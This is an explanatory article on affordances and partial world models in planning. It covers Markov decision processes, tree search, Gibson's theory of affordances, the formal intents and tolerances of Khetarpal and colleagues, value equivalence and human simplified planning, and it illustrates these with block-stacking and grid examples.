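# Affordances and partial world models in large language models: what an agent needs to know to plan, and how to test whether it knows it

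## Background: planning with a model of the world

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that acts on its surroundings to reach a goal, such as a robot that sorts parcels or a program that operates a web browser. Some agents plan, which means that before acting they predict where different courses of action would lead and choose one that reaches the goal. To do this they need a *world model*, which predicts the next state of the world from its current state and a possible action. A complete world model is very hard to build because the world is large and most of what an agent could try at any moment would fail or do nothing. One proposal is therefore to predict the results of only the actions that would work in the agent's current situation. The psychologist James Gibson called such possibilities for action *affordances*, and a world model limited to them is a *partial* world model.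 Large language models are trained on text that repeatedly describes what happens when people do things to objects, so they may already contain a usable world model that nobody had to build separately.

### States, actions and rewards

Picture a robot arm above a table with three blocks on it, red, green and blue. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, ran their experiments on a simulated table of this kind. The standard description of such a situation is a *Markov decision process*. Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *What can I do here?*, define it by five components:

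- A set of *states* $S$. A state is a full description of the table at one moment, for instance "red is on green; green and blue are on the table".
- A set of *actions* $A$, such as "put blue on red".
- *Transition probabilities* $P(s' \mid s, a)$: the probability that the next state is $s'$ if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. Suppose the gripper fails to lift a block one time in twenty. For "put blue on red" in the state above, $P$ then gives 0.95 to the tower of blue on red on green, and 0.05 to the table as it was.
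- A *reward* $r(s, a)$, a number that scores the step. It could be 10 for the move that completes the desired tower and 0 for every other move.
- A *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. A reward that arrives $t$ steps from now counts $\gamma^t$ times its size.

"Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action. So if one of the blocks is sticky from an old spill, the state has to include the stickiness.

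A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule for choosing. It gives an action for each state, or a probability for each possible action. Its *value* in a state is the discounted reward that an agent following it can expect from there on:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\, R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \dots \,\right]$$

Here $R_t$ is the reward that arrives $t$ steps from now, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over everything that can happen when the agent starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a policy that finishes the tower on its third move earns $0.9^2 \times 10 = 8.1$, and one that dawdles until the fifth earns about 6.6. The best achievable values satisfy an equation that goes back to Richard Bellman:

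$$V^*(s) = \max_a \left( r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V^*(s') \right)$$

An agent acts optimally if it always picks an action that attains the maximum. The right-hand side depends on the transition probabilities, so an agent can't compute it without them or an approximation $\hat{P}$. An agent with neither can still learn a good policy by trial and error, but it can't work one out in advance. *Model-based reinforcement learning* refers to methods that estimate $\hat{P}$ (and the reward, where it is unknown) and then plan as if the estimate were true.

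A robot's lowest-level actions are things like joint angles, and stacking one block takes many of them. Roboticists usually plan instead over *abstract actions*, also called *options*, which are routines such as "pick up the orange block and place it at position x, y", each with its own low-level controller. The planner treats each routine as one step, so the relevant probability becomes $P(s' \mid s, o)$, the chance that the table is in state $s'$ once routine $o$, started in $s$, has finished. "Put blue on red" was already an abstract action.

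### Planning as search

In the lecture slides *Planning and Learning*, Platt defines planning broadly as any computation that uses a model to create or improve a policy. Platt also distinguishes two kinds of model. A distribution model lists every possible next state with its probability, while a sample model returns one next state at a time, as a simulator does. A sample model is enough for most kinds of search.

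The simplest way to use a sample model is a *rollout*, which simulates a sequence of actions without moving any real blocks. The agent starts from the current state of the table, picks a first move, and gets the next state from the model. It then continues with random actions for a fixed number of steps, adding up the reward. After many rollouts for each possible first move, the agent chooses the one with the highest average total.

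*Monte Carlo tree search* makes better use of the same rollouts by storing what they find in a tree, with states as nodes and actions as the edges between them. Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, describe its four phases. In *selection*, the algorithm walks down from the present table to the edge of the tree, at each state taking the action with the highest score

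$$Q(s,a) + w\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s')}}$$

Here $Q$ is the current estimate of the future reward from that action, $N$ counts earlier visits to a state, $s'$ is the state the action leads to, and $w$ is a weight. If the search has rarely tried an action, $N(s')$ is small and the second term is large, which keeps the search from settling on the first decent action it finds. *Expansion* uses the model to add new states below the selected one. *Simulation* is a rollout from there. *Back-propagation* carries the resulting reward back up the path and updates $Q$ for every action along it.

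In the 2026 tabletop experiments, Khetarpal and colleagues use a plainer variant. Each simulation adds one unvisited state by choosing at random among untried actions, and random rollouts then extend to at most ten states in search of one with a reward of +10. They allow four simulations. With so few, the result depends heavily on which actions the search tries. It also depends heavily on the model's accuracy, because errors accumulate along a rollout. If each predicted state is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all ten states in a chain are right only about 60% of the time.

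### What a full model costs

A *full model* predicts the outcome of every action in every state. If we ignore positions on the table and record only what each block sits on, three blocks have 13 arrangements: one with all three separate, six with a pair and a single block, and six with a tower of three. There are nine moves, because each block can go to the table or onto either of the other two. A full model of the blocks therefore covers 13 × 9 = 117 state–action pairs. The move works in only 30 of them, meaning that it changes the arrangement and that nothing sits on the block being moved or on the block it is moved onto.

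| Blocks | Arrangements | Moves | State–action pairs | Pairs in which the move works | Sequences of five moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 9 | 117 | 30 (26%) | 59,049 |
| 5 | 501 | 25 | 12,525 | 2,140 (17%) | 9,765,625 |
| 7 | 37,633 | 49 | 1,844,017 | 235,074 (13%) | 282,475,249 |

These figures understate what a full model has to cover. A routine that takes coordinates, like "place it at x, y", has many more versions than "put it on the table", and the state has to record the coordinates too. Failures are also hard to model. Moving a block from the top of one tower to the top of another has one likely result, but pulling the bottom block out of a tower of seven has a great many. A full model has to assign the right probability to each of them, even though no sensible planner would make that move.

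The last column matters most for search. Suppose a tower has red on top, green in the middle and blue at the bottom, and the goal is the same tower upside down. The only three-move solution is to move red to the table, then green onto red, then blue onto green. A search over all nine moves covers $9^3 = 729$ three-move sequences, but only ten of those consist entirely of moves that work.

With $n$ actions there are $n^L$ sequences of length $L$. If exactly one of them solves the task, a search that draws sequences at random takes $n^L$ attempts on average, as Khetarpal and colleagues point out in the 2026 paper. If the search considers only $k$ actions, and those $k$ are enough for the task, it takes $k^L$ attempts on average. On the seven-block table, about six of the 49 moves work in an average arrangement, so a five-move task would take very roughly 8,000 attempts instead of 282 million.

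A model can be partial in two ways. It can make predictions for only some state–action pairs, or it can predict only some features of the next state, such as which blocks are free to move but not their exact positions.

### Two senses of "world model"

The phrase "world model" has another use, and people who argue about whether neural networks have world models are sometimes arguing about different things. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, notes that the field has no consensus on the term and distinguishes two overlapping senses. The first is a compact internal representation of the present situation, used to understand what is there and how it is related. The second is a model used for prediction, which is tested by whether it can simulate what happens next. Proponents of both senses cite Kenneth Craik, who proposed in the 1940s that minds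 carry small working models of reality and use them to anticipate events.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, define the representational sense precisely. Roughly, a network contains a world model if some simple function, typically a linear one, maps its internal activations to a simplified description of the state of the world. In one of their examples, researchers could read the board position from the activations of a network trained on the board game Othello. To rule out trivial cases, they add that a model counts as learned only if an equally simple function can't extract the same description directly from the input. They deliberately leave out the effects of actions.

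A system can have a world model in one of these senses without having one in the other. A program could predict every next position in tic-tac-toe from a look-up table of move sequences. It would have a perfect model in the predictive sense, but Li and colleagues think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. A robot whose activations encode the position of every block would have a world model in the first sense, but it would lack a predictive one if it could not work out what would happen when its arm pulled out the green block.

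*LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (Mitchell, 2025) describes a scale of world models from the computer scientist Jacob Andreas. The lowest level is a look-up table, which contains only stored answers. The next is a map, such as a map of the solar system that shows which planet is closest to the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, also shows where the planets will be relative to each other tomorrow. Predicting how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five percent heavier requires a simulator that includes gravity. Planning also depends on what-if questions, though usually simpler ones, such as how the objects on a table would be arranged after each possible move.

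From here on, "world model" means the predictor. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses the term the same way, defining a world model as any approximation $\hat{P}$ of the transition probabilities whose error stays within a bound, $|\hat{P}(s' \mid s,a) - P(s' \mid s,a)| \le \epsilon$. The definition allows the system to store its predictions in any form, so the tic-tac-toe table qualifies. Whether a model generalises to tables it has never seen is a separate question that has to be tested by experiment.

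### A language model as predictor and as proposer

A language model generates a continuation of a text, called the *prompt*. To use one as a world model, an engineer writes a state and an action into the prompt and asks for the result, such as what a table will look like after a given move. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) calls such a predictor a *text world model*. A suitable prompt can turn an off-the-shelf language model into one without special training. The survey distinguishes this use from an ordinary chatbot reply by its counterfactual role, meaning that the output describes the state that would result if the agent took the action.

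Hao and colleagues did this for blocks in 2023. Their prompt lists four actions (pick up, unstack, put down, stack) and the rules that govern them, for instance that the hand must be empty before it can pick anything up. Worked examples follow. In one, a brown block lies on the table with nothing on it, and the action is to pick it up. The example states the change, that the hand was empty and now holds the brown block, and then gives the whole new state. The prompt ends with the actual state and action, and the language model fills in the change. *Cogito, Ergo Ludo*, a 2025 paper, describes an agent of the same type that also predicts rewards. For each candidate action, the language model writes out some reasoning and then predicts the next state and the reward in plain sentences.

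With a different prompt, the same language model can act as a *proposer*, which lists the moves to consider for a given table. In the 2026 experiments, Khetarpal and colleagues use a pre-trained, text-only model in both roles, and the search tries only the moves that the proposer lists. The proposer's prompt includes general rules, such as that a block is movable only if its colour is present and nothing is on top of it, so the model only has to apply the rules to the current table. In their block experiments, Hao and colleagues generated the valid moves from the rules of the domain, so the language model didn't have to propose any. They used the model's probability for each move as part of that move's score.

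Adding search to prediction helped a great deal in that early work. With 20 rounds of tree search, LLaMA-33B, a weak model by present standards, solved 88% of four-move block problems and 42% of six-move problems. When it wrote out a plan step by step instead, it solved 2% of the four-move problems and none of the six-move problems. But search can take many queries. If each predicted step takes one call to the language model, a ten-step rollout takes ten calls, and a search over moves that can't work wastes most of its calls.

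This raises three questions. The first is which parts of the world a planner has to model. The counts for the block table show that leaving out the failures makes the model much smaller, but the planner can't complete the task if its model also leaves out a necessary move. The second is whether a competent agent must have a world model at all, since it might act well out of something like habit, with no internal predictor. Richens and colleagues proved that for agents that reliably achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, the policy alone determines an approximate $\hat{P}$. It is less obvious how much of this holds for an agent that is competent only with the actions its situation affords. The third is whether language models have such a model. To show that they do, they would have to identify the moves that work on a given table and correctly describe the table afterwards, not just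 write fluently about blocks.

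## What an affordance is, and how it differs from related notions

Gibson made up the noun *affordance* for what the environment offers an animal, "either for good or ill". His 1979 book chapter *The Theory of Affordances* starts with the ground, which supports an animal if its surface is nearly level, nearly flat, wide enough and rigid enough. A physicist could measure each of these properties, but whether the surface supports an animal also depends on the animal. The surface of a pond supports a water bug but not a cow. A seat has to be about knee-high, so a child needs a lower one than an adult. A person can grasp a five-inch cube in one hand, but not a ten-inch one.

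Psychologists and philosophers still disagree about what kind of thing an affordance is. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the standard view since 1981 is that an affordance is a disposition of the object, like the fragility of glass. A climbable stair and a person able to climb together produce climbing. Anthony Chemero and Thomas Stoffregen argued in 2003 that an affordance is instead a relation between the animal and features of its environment. On either view, an affordance doesn't depend on what the animal wants at the moment. Gibson disagreed on this point with the Gestalt psychologist Kurt Koffka, who thought that a postbox attracts people only when they have a letter to send. Gibson replied that a postbox affords letter-mailing to anyone who writes letters in a community with a postal service, whether or not they have one to post today.

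The concept of an affordance fits a little oddly in a theory of world models, because Gibson wanted to do without internal models. Segundo-Ortin and Raja, in *Ecological Psychology*, quote Gibson as having "no patience" with attempts to insert mediating steps between stimulus and response. If an ant directly perceives that honey is edible, it doesn't have to identify the honey, remember that honey contains sugar, and infer that the honey is edible. Khetarpal and colleagues use affordances to decide what an internal model should contain, which is close to the opposite of Gibson's purpose.

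The dispute about animals continues. In *The illusion of internal models in biological movement*, Mangalam (2025) argues that movement arises from the coupling of body and surroundings, and that researchers can fit an internal model to almost any behaviour after the fact. Mangalam accepts that such models work well in engineered systems with explicit control loops, so the criticism doesn't apply to a robot whose designers gave it a predictor. The criticism is harder to dismiss for language models, because nobody deliberately built such a model into them, so a test for one must be able to give a negative result.

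### Intents and tolerance

To decide whether an action works, one first has to state what it is for. In 2020 Khetarpal and colleagues called this the *intent* of the action. The intent $I_a$ of an action $a$ gives, for each state $s$, a probability distribution over next states, which is the distribution that the action ought to produce. The action meets its intent in $s$ to degree $\epsilon$ if

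$$d\big(I_a(s),\, P(\cdot \mid s,a)\big) \le \epsilon$$

Here $P(\cdot \mid s,a)$ is the distribution that the action really produces, and $d$ is the *total variation distance*:

$$d(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|$$

This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no possible outcome in common.

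An *affordance set* $\mathcal{AF}_\mathcal{I}$ is then a set of state–action pairs in which every action meets its intent to degree $\epsilon$. A set that leaves out some qualifying pairs also fits this definition, but the paper's examples use the largest set that fits, which is the natural reading. The definition doesn't require the agent to have a model, because whether a pair qualifies depends on the intent and on what would really happen.

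Take a robot on a grid of square cells that tries to move one cell to the right. It succeeds with probability $p$ and otherwise stays where it is. The intent puts all its probability on the right-hand cell, so the distance is

$$d = \frac{1}{2}\big(|1-p| + |0-(1-p)|\big) = 1-p$$

The move is therefore an affordance only if $\epsilon$ is at least $1-p$. If the robot succeeds 80% of the time, the move qualifies with a tolerance of 0.2 or 0.3 but not with 0.1. If there is a wall between the two cells, the robot always stays put. The intended and actual outcomes never match, so the distance is 1 and the move doesn't qualify for any $\epsilon$ below 1. At $\epsilon = 1$, every move qualifies, including a move into a wall.

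The paper states that any $\epsilon$ below the success probability gives the same affordance set. That can't be right, since with a success probability of 0.8, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.3$ give different sets. The statement is true of $\kappa = 1-\epsilon$, which the paper uses in its graphs, so this is probably a notation error.

When an intent is written as a distribution, an action can do what was asked and still be far from the intent. Suppose the instruction is to put a block anywhere on a table with ten places, and the intent gives each place a probability of 0.1. A robot that always uses the third place follows the instruction, but its distance from the intent is 0.9. Khetarpal and colleagues avoid this in their learning experiments by using an *intent-completion function*, which checks whether the new state is among the acceptable ones. The robot passes this check every time,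 which is usually what a designer wants, though the check isn't quite the same as the definition.

### Routines and families of tasks

Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues (2021), in *Temporally Abstract Partial Models*, extended the definition to abstract actions. A routine such as "pick up the red block" passes through many states before it ends, so its intent is a distribution over whole *trajectories*, meaning sequences of states and low-level actions from start to finish. The test is otherwise the same, with the letter $\zeta$ (zeta) for the tolerance:

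$$d\big(P_I(\tau \mid s,o),\, P(\tau \mid s,o)\big) \le \zeta$$

$\tau$ is a trajectory, $P_I$ is its intended probability when routine $o$ starts in state $s$, and $P$ is its actual probability. A single action is the special case where the trajectory has one step.

Whether a routine is an affordance depends on how much of the trajectory the intent specifies. Suppose a gripper fails to lift a block one time in twenty, and the routine allows a second try. If the intent is to lift the block cleanly on the first try, the distance is 0.05. If the intent is only that the block ends up in the gripper, the routine fails only when both tries fail, so the distance is $0.05^2 = 0.0025$. With a tolerance of 0.01, the routine is an affordance under the second intent but not the first. The 2021 paper suggests that most useful intents will specify the endpoint, or the endpoint and the time taken.

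An agent that faces many tasks needs to know which of its routines it can rely on in all of them. In 2026 Khetarpal and colleagues proposed a definition for this. They imagine that each task $T$ comes from some distribution of related tasks. An affordance set is *distribution-robust* with constants $\zeta$ and $\delta$ if, for every pair $(s,o)$ in it,

$$\Pr_T\Big(d\big(P_I(\tau \mid s,o,T),\, P(\tau \mid s,o,T)\big) \ge \zeta\Big) \le \delta$$

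The constant $\zeta$ limits how badly a routine may miss its intent within one task, and $\delta$ limits the share of tasks in which the routine may exceed that limit.

Two routines with the same average success can differ in whether they are robust. Suppose a warehouse robot has a suction cup and a claw. The suction cup lifts every parcel on 90% of shifts and none on the other 10%, when the parcels are wet. The claw lifts parcels nine times in ten on every shift. Both succeed 90% of the time overall, but only lifting by suction is robust when $\zeta = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.1$, and only lifting by claw is robust when $\zeta = 0.15$ and $\delta = 0.05$.

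The 2026 paper also sorts intents by what they depend on. A *task-agnostic* intent depends on the agent's body and abilities. A robot with a gripper can pick up a visible red block with nothing on top of it, whether its job is to build a tower, clean the table or sort by colour. A *task-specific* intent is achievable only in some tasks. One example in the paper is placing a block inside another, which requires a hollow block of the right size.

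Another of the paper's examples, stacking red on blue, is less convincing. The paper classifies it as task-specific because stacking would be useless, or even wrong, if the job were to put all the blocks in a box. But the formal definition depends only on whether the intended outcome occurs, and the robot could stack the blocks just as well during that job, so by that definition stacking isn't task-specific. If the tasks share the same physics and differ only in their rewards, a routine with a fixed intent achieves that intent in all of them or in none, and $\delta$ makes no difference.

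### Preconditions, masks and values

Planning programs limited their actions to suitable situations long before anyone called this affordance. STRIPS, which Fikes and Nilsson published in 1971, describes an action by its preconditions and effects. For example, a robot's hand must be empty before it can pick up a block. An action is *applicable* if its preconditions hold. If the world is deterministic, the rules are correct, and the intent of each action is its listed effects, then every applicable action is also an affordance.

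When actions can fail, an applicable action may not be an affordance. If a worn gripper drops a third of the blocks it picks up, picking up a free block is still applicable, but it isn't an affordance at $\epsilon = 0.1$. An action can also be an affordance without being applicable. Suppose the intent of "put the blue block on the table" is only that the blue block ends up there. If it is already there, the action meets its intent without doing anything, even though the hand holds no block to put down. To exclude such cases, a designer has to make the change part of the intent. The distinction is loose in practice, and the rules given to the language model as intents in the 2026 paper resemble preconditions.

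Options have something similar, an *initiation set*, which contains the states where the agent may start the option. But an option that can start in a state may not achieve its intended result from there. In the 2021 paper's experiments, a taxi on a five-by-five grid has to pick up a passenger at one of four marked squares and take them to another. There are 500 states and 75 options: driving to, picking up at and dropping off at each of the 25 squares. Every option can start in any state, so the initiation sets exclude none of the 37,500 state-option pairs. For example, an empty taxi can start "drop off at the red square" and drive there, even though it has no passenger to drop off.

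The tightest affordance set that Khetarpal and colleagues built by hand for the taxi has 4,000 state-option pairs. It pairs each of the 500 states with the same eight options, which are picking up and dropping off at each of the four marked squares. Because the options are the same in every state, the set still includes dropping off a passenger when the taxi is empty. A classifier that learned from experience in which states the taxi could achieve the corresponding eight intents reduced the set to 2,000 pairs.

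An *action mask* is a filter that blocks some actions in each state. Any affordance set can serve as a mask, but masks can also come from other sources. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, used masks derived from human data, but what people usually do is only a rough guide to what would work. Unlike an intent, which is also a rough prediction of the next state, a mask contains no information about what the permitted actions achieve.

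The word "affordance" already had a different meaning in this branch of AI. In *Affordance-Aware Planning*, Abel, Barth-Maron and colleagues (2015) treat affordances as knowledge that a designer adds to a Markov decision process to prune actions. Each affordance maps a condition on the state and a type of goal to a list of relevant actions. If there is a free block on the table and the goal is to build something, the list might include lifting and stacking but not sweeping the table. In *Goal-Based Action Priors*, Abel, Hershkowitz and colleagues (2015) add a version in which the agent learns from experience how likely each action is to be optimal for a given state and goal.

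Both versions assume that someone has already divided the world into classes of objects, and that the planner starts with a complete model of what actions do. The 2020 theory needs neither assumption, and it also leaves out the goal. Ecological psychologists use the word *invitations* for the few affordances that a person notices and that are relevant to them at the time. The affordances of Abel and colleagues are closer to invitations than to Gibson's affordances.

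An affordance also differs from the value of an action because its definition leaves out the goal. In an example from the 2020 paper, a coffee machine affords making coffee even to someone about to go to sleep, because it would still produce coffee even if the reward for drinking it were negative. The planner therefore has to compare the values of actions itself, but it can use the same affordance set for tasks with quite different rewards.

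When the stakes are high, the tolerance can rule out an action worth trying. Suppose a delivery robot is rolling towards a staircase and its worn emergency brake works three times in ten. The robot should try the brake. But the distance between intent and outcome is 0.7, so with any $\epsilon$ below that, the planner excludes braking. The tolerance depends only on the 70% chance of failure, not on whether the alternative is a short delay or a wrecked robot.

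### Hard cases

Suppose a coffee machine makes coffee and also floods the kitchen. An intent is a distribution over complete next states, and the intended state has a dry kitchen, so the distance between the intended and actual outcomes is 1 and the machine fails the test. Harmless side effects count in the same way. If the designer forgot that making coffee lowers the level in the water tank, an ordinary machine fails too. The practical solution is an intent-completion function that checks only for coffee in the cup, but the machine that floods the kitchen then passes.

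How much harm follows depends on where the planner gets its predictions. If it uses the intent itself in place of the transition probabilities, which the 2020 paper allows, it predicts the coffee but not the flood. If it learns from data what happens after each action in the affordance set, it can learn to predict the flood, which a sensible reward function will penalize. Khetarpal and colleagues leave long-term side effects that match no intent to future work.

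Gibson's concept included harm from the beginning. A knife affords cutting and being cut, and the edge of a cliff affords falling off. An intent is a desired outcome, so falling off is unlikely to be one, and the planner in the 2020 paper treats pairs outside the affordance set as impossible. That is fine for a robot that only has to keep away from the edge, but one that has to make a balcony safe for a toddler would need to predict the fall.

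Useful outcomes can be missing from the list too. Gibson mentions a chimpanzee behind bars that uses a stick to pull in a banana. If a designer had listed only lifting and throwing as intents for sticks, pulling in a banana would not be in the affordance set, even though the arm and stick can do it. A gripper that fails to lift a block may accidentally push it to the right place, but the planner ignores this outcome because it doesn't meet the intent of lifting.

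In their 2026 paper, Khetarpal and colleagues say the expected number of attempts is infinite if a task requires an intent that isn't on the list. They remedy this by giving intents outside the list a small probability, so that the search occasionally tries one.

The tolerance can also be so strict that no affordances remain. If the gripper fails one time in twenty with every block, each lift is at distance 0.05 from its intent. All the lifts are affordances at $\epsilon = 0.05$, but none are at $\epsilon = 0.04$, so a planner that can only lift has nothing to choose from. The set shrinks more gradually if reliability varies. In one of the 2020 grid experiments, the chance of success is drawn uniformly between 0.1 and 1. Among moves that no wall blocks, a tolerance of 0.2 would keep about 22% and a tolerance of 0.05 about 6%. For their planning theorem, Khetarpal and colleagues assume that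 $\epsilon$ is loose enough to leave at least one action in every state.

### Who chooses the intents

The definition doesn't restrict what can be an intent, and without some restriction it would exclude nothing. A robot that pushes against a wall fails if its intent is to move, but succeeds every time if its intent is to stay where it is. Any action in any state perfectly satisfies the intent $I_a(s) = P(\cdot \mid s,a)$, which is whatever the action really does. If designers could use these intents, every state-action pair would be an affordance and the partial model would be a full model again. So an affordance set depends on someone's choice of purposes as well as on the agent and its environment, whereas Gibson's postbox affords letter-mailing even if nobody has specified that purpose.

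According to the 2020 paper, the intents could be fixed in advance, come from a planner or a person who works with the agent, or be learned and adapted over time. All three papers by Khetarpal and colleagues fix them in advance. The grid experiments use movement in particular directions, and the taxi experiments use having or dropping off a passenger at the marked squares. In the tabletop experiments, the intents are sentences in a prompt, so the designers don't have to program an intent-completion function, but the language model has to interpret the sentences correctly as well as apply them to the table.

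In the earlier work, the agents were given a list of intents and learned where they could achieve them. In one experiment from 2020, an agent moved around a square box that a wall divided in two. The four intents were moving right, left, up and down by more than a set minimum. The agent took random steps, and an intent-completion function labeled each step with the intents it achieved. A small neural network learned from these labels to predict which intents a step would achieve from a given position. After 2,000 training updates, it correctly predicted that a step up and to the right wouldn't move the agent right when there was a wall immediately to its right.

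The three papers suggest ways to learn the intents themselves, but none tests one. The 2020 paper suggests starting from states that are critical for many decisions. The 2021 paper suggests an algorithm that alternates between learning intents and learning affordances, so that it can correct a badly chosen intent later. The 2026 paper describes having to write intents as prompts as a limitation, and suggests instead generating intent-completion programs automatically and identifying affordances from recorded behaviour. Task-agnostic intents narrow the choice somewhat, because a robot with a gripper is obviously suited to lifting and placing things. But it can also push a block, tap it or knock over a tower, and someone still has to decide which of these to include.

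## What a planner loses by modelling only part of the world

A robot whose list of intents leaves out pushing will never plan to push a block, but it has less to learn and less to search. Whether the partial model is better overall depends on how much data the agent has and whether it needs anything the model leaves out.

### Two ways to model less

In a busy park it is hard to predict what a dog will do next, but it is easy if someone has just thrown a ball. Talvitie and Singh (2008), in *Simple Local Models for Complex Dynamical Systems*, use this example to introduce *local models*, which make only certain predictions, and only in certain situations. They define a local model by two lists. The *histories of interest* are the situations in which the model must make predictions, and the *tests of interest* are the future events it must predict. Shortening either list gives a partial model.

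Suppose a ball moves along a row of 100 pixels. At each step it stays put with probability 0.5 and otherwise moves one pixel in its current direction, turning round at the ends. A complete model has to track 100 positions and two directions, or about 200 states. A model that predicts only whether the ball will be on pixel 40 next can treat all distant positions alike. A model that predicts only whether a ball already on pixel 40 will stay there needs no further information, because that probability is always 0.5.

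Talvitie and Singh proved that a local model never has to be more complex than the complete model, where complexity is measured by a quantity closely related to the number of hidden states. Their systems have no actions, so the result doesn't show how well an agent could plan. In 2021 Khetarpal and colleagues applied the distinction between local and complete models to agents. Affordances limit the state–action pairs a model covers, but not the features it predicts.

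Leaving out some predictions can make a model much simpler. *Learning to Make Predictions In Partially Observable Environments Without a Generative Model* (Talvitie and Singh, 2014) shows this with the street game Three Card Monte. A dealer shows the player an ace among three cards, turns the cards face down and swaps them two at a time. To win, the player only has to know where the ace is now. A model needs just three states for this, one for each position of the ace, because each observed swap determines the ace's next position. A model that could simulate the whole game would also have to predict the dealer's next swap, so it would need a model of how the dealer makes decisions.

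But the three-state model can't be used for a rollout that includes future swaps. A rollout feeds each predicted state back into the model, so each prediction has to contain everything the next one depends on. A model restricted to certain actions avoids this problem because it predicts the whole next state whenever it makes a prediction.

### Keeping only what affects the value

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, propose that a model should contain whatever the planner's calculations depend on. Many planners repeatedly update an estimate $v$ of how much each state is worth. For a policy $\pi$, the updated worth of a state is

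$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s') \,\right]$$

where the policy picks the action $a$ and the world picks the next state $s'$. This calculation is a *Bellman update*. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions $v$ if they give the same update for every policy and function in those sets.

A value-equivalent model can be quite wrong about what will happen. Suppose a move leads half the time to a state worth 6 and half the time to a state worth 10. A model that always predicts a state worth 8 gives the same update, so a planner that uses these values makes the same choice.

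With more functions, fewer such errors are possible. On the three-block table, a probability distribution over the 13 arrangements has 12 free numbers, because the probabilities must add up to 1. If the policies together try every action, each sufficiently different function fixes one of these numbers for every state–action pair, so 12 such functions leave only the true model. Grimm and colleagues proved more generally that as the sets of policies and functions grow, the set of equivalent models shrinks until it contains only a perfect description of the environment.

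They tested the idea on models too small to represent their worlds exactly: a grid with four rooms, a game of catching a falling object, and a pole balanced on a cart. They compared value-equivalent training with *maximum likelihood*, the standard method, which makes the observed transitions as probable as possible under the model. Planning with the value-equivalent models gave better policies, especially when the models were very small. The paper suggests that the same principle explains the success of MuZero, DeepMind's program that plans with a learned model in games such as chess and Go.

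The saving depends on the task, though. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), a follow-up, emphasizes that such models can disregard aspects of the environment unrelated to the task. If the task changes from building a tower with red on top to building one with blue on top, two arrangements that used to have the same value may now have different values, and the old model may not distinguish them. An affordance-based model predicts the arrangement itself, so an agent can reuse the model when only the reward changes.

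### What people leave out when they plan

People also plan with simplified models. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, suppose that a person keeps only some of the cause-and-effect relationships in a task and plans as if the others didn't exist. They call the chosen subset $c$ a *construal* and score it by

$$\text{VOR}(c) = U(\pi_c) - |c|$$

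VOR stands for "value of representation", $\pi_c$ is the plan that looks best under the construal, $U$ is how well that plan works in the real task, and $|c|$ is the number of relationships the person has to keep in mind.

In the first experiment, 161 people each steered a dot through 12 mazes. Every maze had walls in the shape of a cross and seven obstacles, all visible. The model applies a penalty of 1 for each step and for each obstacle in the construal, so an obstacle is worth including only if ignoring it would add more than one step. After each maze, the participants rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. On a scale from 0 to 1, reported awareness rose by about 0.13 for each standard deviation increase in the model's probability of including the obstacle.

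To test whether people simply remember the obstacles they pass, Ho and colleagues designed mazes in which some obstacles were important for choosing a route but far from the best path. Participants then saw two possible obstacles and said which one had been in the maze. The model predicted their accuracy too. It still helped to explain their answers after the researchers accounted for what two other groups remembered, one that had looked at the same patterns without planning and one that had followed a trail of "breadcrumbs" along someone else's route. In another version, participants had to move the mouse over an obstacle to see it, and they looked more often and for longer at the ones the model included.

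The simplification isn't perfect. *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning* (da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed these data and ran a new eye-tracking experiment. People tended to notice irrelevant obstacles that were close to relevant ones. Their awareness matched the model better when most of the relevant obstacles were on one side of the maze, which makes it easier to concentrate attention.

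A construal that ignores an obstacle still predicts what happens when the agent moves into it, namely that the agent will pass through. An affordance-based model makes no prediction for a move it leaves out, and the planner excludes that move. Ignoring the obstacle is harmless if the plan never goes that way, but excluding a move does harm if the plan needs it.

To find the best construals, Ho and colleagues had a program make a plan using each of the 128 subsets of the seven obstacles and test each plan in the true maze. This procedure requires a full model of the maze, so it doesn't give a machine a way to save effort. They leave open how people find good construals.

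### How wrong intents can be before plans fail

Khetarpal and colleagues proved in 2020 how much an agent can lose if it uses the intents themselves as its model, planning as though every action did exactly what it was meant to do. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and $R_{max}$, and no action's real outcome is further than $\epsilon$ from its intent. Then, whatever the starting state, the agent's policy falls short of the best achievable value by at most

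$$\frac{2\epsilon\gamma R_{max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The formula is easiest to understand in pieces. No state is worth more than $R_{max}/(1-\gamma)$, the value of receiving the maximum reward at every step forever. If the model puts a share $\epsilon$ of the probability in the wrong place, it misjudges the worth of the next state by at most $\epsilon R_{max}/(1-\gamma)$, which counts $\gamma$ times as much because it lies one step ahead. The same error can recur at every later step, and adding up the discounted errors gives another factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. The 2 is there because the agent may overrate the plan it chooses and also underrate a plan it rejects. (The paper states the theorem for a distance without the ½ in the total variation distance. Because rewards can't be negative, the same formula holds with the ½.)

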